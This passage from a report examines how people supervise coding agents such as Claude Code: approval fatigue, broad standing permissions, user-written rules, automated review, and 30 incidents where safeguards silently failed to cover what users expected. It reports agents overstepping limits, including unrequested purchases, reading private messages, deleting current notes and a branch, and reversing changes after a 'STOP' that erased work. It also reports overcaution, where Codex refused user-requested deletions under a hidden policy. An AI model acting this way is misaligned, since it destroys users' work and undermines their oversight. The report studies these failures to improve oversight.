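The fall from 17% to 5% resembles the cry-wolf effect. Researchers on coding agents call it approval fatigue when people stop paying attention to prompts after approving many of them. But fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the result. If testers had stopped 17% of the commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143 and still approved the other 874. Most testers who saw the command early also approved it.

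Some of these early approvals may come from testers' existing habits. Others may have been reasonable, since a command that would be disastrous on a developer's own machine can do little damage in a test environment. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of the 107 developers who answered the permission questions said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers had no work of their own to lose, so 13.6% probably understates how many people would stop the same command at work, though it is unclear by how much because people at work also have deadlines.

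The later drop is not purely a sign of fatigue either, because someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

Based on the Anthropic figures, combining the testers' decisions with the automated review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053). Testers stopped only 6 commands that the review allowed, while the review stopped 800 that testers approved. People paying close attention would presumably have added more.

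### Turning the prompts off

Many users had already chosen to answer fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

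Standing permissions vary greatly in how much they let an agent do. A rule that lets it run a program that formats code removes harmless prompts at almost no risk. But 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Permission to run Python gives the agent nearly as much freedom as permission to run every shell command, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

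These users could have silenced only the harmless prompts, but they would have had to work out which commands were safe, whereas a broad rule took one line. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved actions that the user had set the software to approve automatically. The reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file one when nothing goes wrong.

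Letting people write their own permission rules does not necessarily make them safer, even when the rules are in plain language. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

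One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an automated review let some actions through and sent the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved each action | Automated review first | Wrote their own rules |
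|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. All three groups rated their control highly, so feeling in control didn't show how well people were protected. Yan can't explain why the people who wrote rules approved more often. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

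The second group's result is some evidence against the idea that people approve bad requests only because most requests are harmless. Seven of their ten prompts were for actions they had not asked for, a far higher share than with any coding agent, and they still approved nearly half of those. Some of these approvals were not mistakes, though. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group were happy to allow. People also spent no real money when they approved a $25 lounge pass, because the day was imaginary.

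### Trust, fatigue or better supervision

Users can supervise an agent by approving its actions at prompts, or by watching it work and interrupting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 while manual approval was still the default, reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

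Anthropic interprets this as a steady growth of trust and a change in how people supervise. On this view, new users check each step before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the figures as a sign that oversight is changing form instead of disappearing.

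Growing trust is probably part of the explanation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of developers said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, and 32% said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People whose trust is calibrated should intervene less as an agent improves.

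But the usage data measure how much people depended on the agent, which things other than trust could have increased. Everyone started with the prompts on, so someone who never wanted them would appear to have gained trust once she found the setting to turn them off. The most experienced users were also unusual. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Most people who disliked or distrusted the agent would have stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

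Fatigue and haste also lead people to approve more. In the survey, 34% of developers admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat a long run of approvals as a lasting preference, because software that learns from those approvals may grant permissions the user never thought about. Their respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people may underreport carelessness.

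The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of good supervision than it seems. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, but once she turns the prompts off, she can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions should therefore rise even if nobody becomes more watchful.

A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole story. Let m be the share of turns that people interrupt when they approve by hand, and a the share when they don't. If experience changed only how often people used each method, then:

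0.8 × m + 0.2 × a = 5%

0.6 × m + 0.4 × a = 9%

This gives m = 1% and a = 21%. A gap that large is hard to believe, so experienced users probably interrupt more often whichever method they use. The calculation is only approximate because it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns.

Users who interrupt the agent more often may be more alert, or they may be attempting harder tasks that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their reasons for interrupting fit the second explanation at least as well. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical details or correct the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous command was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done that.

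Watching an agent also gives less protection than refusing an action in advance, because an agent can delete a folder in less than a second, before anyone can interrupt it. By January 2026, the longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and people are unlikely to watch turns that long closely.

The published figures can't separate trust from fatigue, because both lead people to approve more after seeing many harmless prompts. A break would help to distinguish them. If people caught more dangerous commands after a night's sleep, fatigue was to blame, since trust should not fade overnight. To test the claim about supervision, researchers would need to count how many harmful actions users stopped in time with each method. Neither Anthropic nor Salerno and colleagues did this.

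### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic responded to the approval figures by taking most of the decisions away from the user. In its auto mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. New sessions on most individual and team plans began in this mode from 14 August 2026. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginner's guide on a Taiwanese developers' forum, reports that an update on 25 September extended this to everyone else. People who had already chosen another default kept it, and anyone can switch back. Some will want to, since 22% of the surveyed developers refused blanket permissions and preferred a prompt each time.

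OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the coding tool Cursor also have automated review. Cursor reports that its version interrupts users at least once in about 7% of chats.

An automated check can also raise false alarms, but far fewer. In March, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff. If that rate still holds, the check stops 89% of harmful commands, as in the August test, and one action in 1,000 is harmful, then it would block about five actions in every 1,000, about one of them harmful. Most blocks would still be false alarms, but a user who reviewed them all would make about five decisions instead of 1,000. Users usually don't have to review any, because the agent tends to find another way to do the task.

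*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues on similar grounds that asking people for approval less often can make them safer. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets hundreds and approves them all. The argument is based on a model of how attention runs out, not on an experiment with people. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts did not refuse more of the unrequested actions than people who saw 18, though even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

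Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. It also covers only flagged sessions, and an AI model graded the harm.

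Anthropic tested its own product in both studies, and it benefits when customers leave the agent to work for longer. The testers were not working on their own code, so the standard that the 89% beat may be too low. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently stress-tested an earlier version and found many misses. In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

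So the evidence supports the new default for people who would otherwise approve nearly everything or turn the prompts off, and they seem to be the majority. No published comparison covers people who review prompts carefully.

Moving from manual approval to automated review also changes the user's difficulty from taking alarms seriously (compliance) to deciding whether silence means that all is well (reliance). Users have little evidence for that decision. The guide's author had worked in auto mode every day but could hardly say what it was guarding against, and realised this only when it blocked a search for stored passwords.

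### Controls whose limits users could not see

People who had set up their own safeguards faced the same uncertainty. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In each incident, a user expected some limit on the agent, but the outcome did not match that expectation.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
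|---|---|---|
| The control existed, but the user could not see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules for a folder applied only when the agent opened files with one particular tool |
| The user relied on a written instruction that nothing enforced | 5 | A user asked to see old notes before the agent deleted them, and it deleted thousands of current ones |
| The user did not know that the agent could do something | 5 | The email address a user signed in with ended up in the records of ten code changes |
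| The control failed | 3 | The software listed 14 rules against dangerous commands as active, but the agent deleted a branch twice |

In the case of the folder rules, the agent edited files with shell commands, so the rules never loaded. One of its commands corrupted a document, and the user noticed only days later, after the damage had spread to the backups. In another case, a display mode meant for screen sharing switched off a user's safeguards for three days, while the software's diagnostic report showed no problem.

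Some Codex users had given the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but it still refused to delete files they had told it to delete, because a hidden setting overrode theirs. The only explanation was "blocked by policy", and they had no way to approve the deletion.

A permission can also cover more than the user has in mind. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. This broke no rule, because the permission specified only where the agent could work, not what the developer wanted done there.

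None of the 30 reports describes a user noticing the problem before the agent acted. In 16, the user noticed only after damage had occurred. This partly reflects how Yan chose the cases, because someone who spots a bad command in time has no incident to report. Users tried to step in during at least 22 of the incidents but fully contained the problem in only 6. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether that would also erase unsaved work.

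These numbers come from 30 well-documented incidents and don't measure how often agents go wrong. Yan coded the incidents alone, and the line between the categories is debatable. For example, a user whose folder rules silently fail to load might well say that the control is broken. But the users were mostly experienced developers, many of whom could read logs or the agent's source code, and they had misjudged what their safeguards covered. More reliable safeguards would have helped in 3 of the 30 cases. In 17 cases, users needed to see which actions each safeguard applied to before they let the agent start.
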